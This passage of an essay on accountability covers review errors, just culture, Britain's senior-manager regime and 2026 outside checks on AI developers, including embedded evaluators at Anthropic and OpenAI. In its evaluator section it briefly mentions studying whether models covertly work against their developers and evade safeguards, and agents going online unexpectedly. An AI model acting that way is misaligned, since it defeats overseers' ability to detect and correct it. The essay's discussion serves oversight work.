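The substitution test is harder to apply than it looks in the first row. If competent reviewers catch 60% of errors, a colleague would probably have caught this one. Under a literal reading of the test, she would then be to blame, and so would every other competent reviewer who misses an error, which each of them does about once a day. The test works for errors that most people miss, such as those in the emissions experiment that required knowledge of accounting rules. For easier errors, the employer should compare her misses with her colleagues' over many cases.

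To find out what a colleague would have done, it would be better for the employer to slip the same case into the normal work of 20 colleagues than to ask them about it, because people who already know that the output was wrong will tend to think they would have noticed. If eight of the 20 approve it, the reviewer's mistake was an ordinary one.

A reviewer in a bad office can pass the test easily, because if everybody there approves cases unread, the substitute would have done so too. The employer should then apply the same test to the manager and ask whether a competent manager who could find out that 264 errors a year were getting through would have kept the quota. Comparing the manager with managers elsewhere may not be enough, because a whole industry can be careless. Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that the owner of two tugs could not excuse their lack of working radios by showing that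 other owners didn't supply them either.

### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, objects in *Just Culture* (2007) that these categories are judgments people make about an act, even though they seem to describe facts about it. He thinks who gets to draw the line between them matters more than where it is.

Different people can judge the same conduct very differently, as an American case shows. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, used an override on an automated medicine cabinet, took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and overlooked the warning on the vial. The patient died. Vaught admitted her mistake, and state health officials at first decided not to discipline her. After a federal inspection made the death public, prosecutors charged Vaught but not the hospital, and the nursing board revoked her licence. In 2022 a jury convicted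 her of criminally negligent homicide.

Dekker prefers to ask who was hurt, what they need and who has a duty to provide it. In the tumour case, these questions would lead the hospital to explain itself to the family and change the quota, whatever it decides about the radiologist. But the family might also need to know that somebody who behaved recklessly will not do so again, so the hospital still has to decide what counts as reckless.

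Even when people disagree about whether a reviewer was reckless, some are better placed to judge than others. The manager who set the quota has an obvious interest in finding the reviewer reckless. The reviewer's peers understand the workload but may protect a friend. I would give more weight to a panel of peers and an outsider than to either peers or an outsider alone. The manager should give evidence to the panel but not sit on it.

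### Naming an accountable executive

Unlike just culture policies, which mostly deal with front-line staff, Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime deals with the people above them. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, which is Thompson's problem of many hands. The regime began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms.

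A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must give the regulator a statement of that person's responsibilities. Banks and other large firms also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together. The certification part covers less senior staff who could do significant harm, and the firm must confirm every year that they are fit for their jobs.

The manager isn't automatically liable when something goes wrong. Under the *duty of responsibility*, the regulator has to prove three things:

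- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
- She did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take.

Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they took reasonable steps, but dropped this in 2016. Regulators can also punish a manager for breaking separate rules of conduct.

Regulators have seldom fined senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous whistleblowing letter. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank had enough evidence that its main supplier was ready for a move to a new computer system in 2018. After the move, many customers could not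 use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB itself £48.65 million, about 600 times as much as Abarca.

Fines may be rare because the regime makes managers more careful, or because regulators find cases hard to prove. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own evaluation in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving behaviour. Firms have reasons to say this to their regulator, and the survey didn't measure whether customers suffered less harm.

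The regime already covers AI in British finance, because a manager who is responsible for lending is also responsible for the software used in it. When the regulators asked in 2022 whether the regime should change because of AI, most respondents thought the existing arrangements were sufficient. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked for guidance on what senior managers must do to prevent harm from AI. Guidance would help, because "reasonable steps" is hard to apply to a model whose errors the manager cannot predict. At a minimum, she could find out what share of those errors her reviewers catch.

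Extending the regime beyond finance would be harder, because it depends on a regulator that approves managers and on rules whose breach can trigger a case. Most American AI developers are subject to neither. The responsibility map is much easier to copy. If OpenAI had kept one that covered its tests, investigators could have seen at once who was supposed to approve the July restart, even if nobody had broken a rule.

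### Outside checks on AI developers in 2026

Investigations start after harm has occurred. In 2026, governments and companies also introduced outside checks that could find bad decisions earlier, though most require the company's consent.

Illinois law requires outside audits of AI developers. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act could limit such state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants to keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules would.

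The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board of directors. The committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This gives directors a recognised duty to know about problems. But the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own auditor and method.

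Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let embedded evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo has an interest in selling this kind of work, but OpenAI's six weeks of warnings support its argument.

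Anthropic gave the more extensive access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted content.

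METR cannot see customer data, the model's architecture or legally privileged information. The lack of access to privileged information could matter a lot after an accident, because companies often have lawyers run their internal inquiries, so the best account of who decided what may be privileged.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of a risk report, needs approval to publish. Accenture, also an evaluator, runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators opposed such commercial ties.

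OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each with a defined task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, for example, will study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an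 approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The restriction on conversations is a serious weakness. Someone on the team that saw agents going online in May might have wanted to tell an outsider without the company knowing. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would solve this.

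| Check | What outsiders can get | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit law | An outside audit | The state |
| White House accord | Whatever access the company gives its chosen auditor | Nobody |
| METR at Anthropic | Broad internal access, with exclusions | No public authority |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Access needed for agreed tasks, with limits on staff contact | No public authority |

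### Whether sanctions reach the right people

Investigations that don't assign blame can let leaders escape accountability. The NTSB's Tempe report described Uber's bad decisions in detail, yet no manager had to answer for them publicly. The remedy is a second body that can impose sanctions, and that body needs evidence. A sensible law would protect what people tell investigators but not the emails, logs and approvals that existed before the accident. If investigators also attribute each decision to a role, which OpenAI's report did not do for the July restart, a regulator or court will know whom to question.

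A threat of punishment can also stop people from reporting problems. In 2001, Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported their own mistakes. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) says the air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Many of these reports were probably about minor events that nobody would have reported before. But reports of aircraft coming too close together also rose, from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

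This is good evidence for protecting reviewers who report their own errors, but weaker evidence against sanctioning executives, because other people usually report an executive's failures. The fine against Staley even protected reporting, because it punished a chief executive for pursuing a whistleblower. The greater danger is that managers will avoid hearing bad news or keep it out of writing, as Australian departments did when they left legal advice in draft. The "reasonable steps" test partly deals with this, because a manager who should have asked cannot plead ignorance.

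The named executive may also become a moral crumple zone, at a higher rank than the human reviewer. Abarca is the only person regulators publicly fined over TSB's failure, although the bank's board had approved the move to the new system. The fine was not arbitrary, because he had real control over the work, but it did not settle whether other executives and directors had asked enough questions.

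As with the named owner of a workflow, the risk is greater if the executive has the title but not the power. A responsibility map should list how much each executive can spend and which systems she can switch off. If an executive can do very little of either, the company should name someone more senior, possibly the chief executive.
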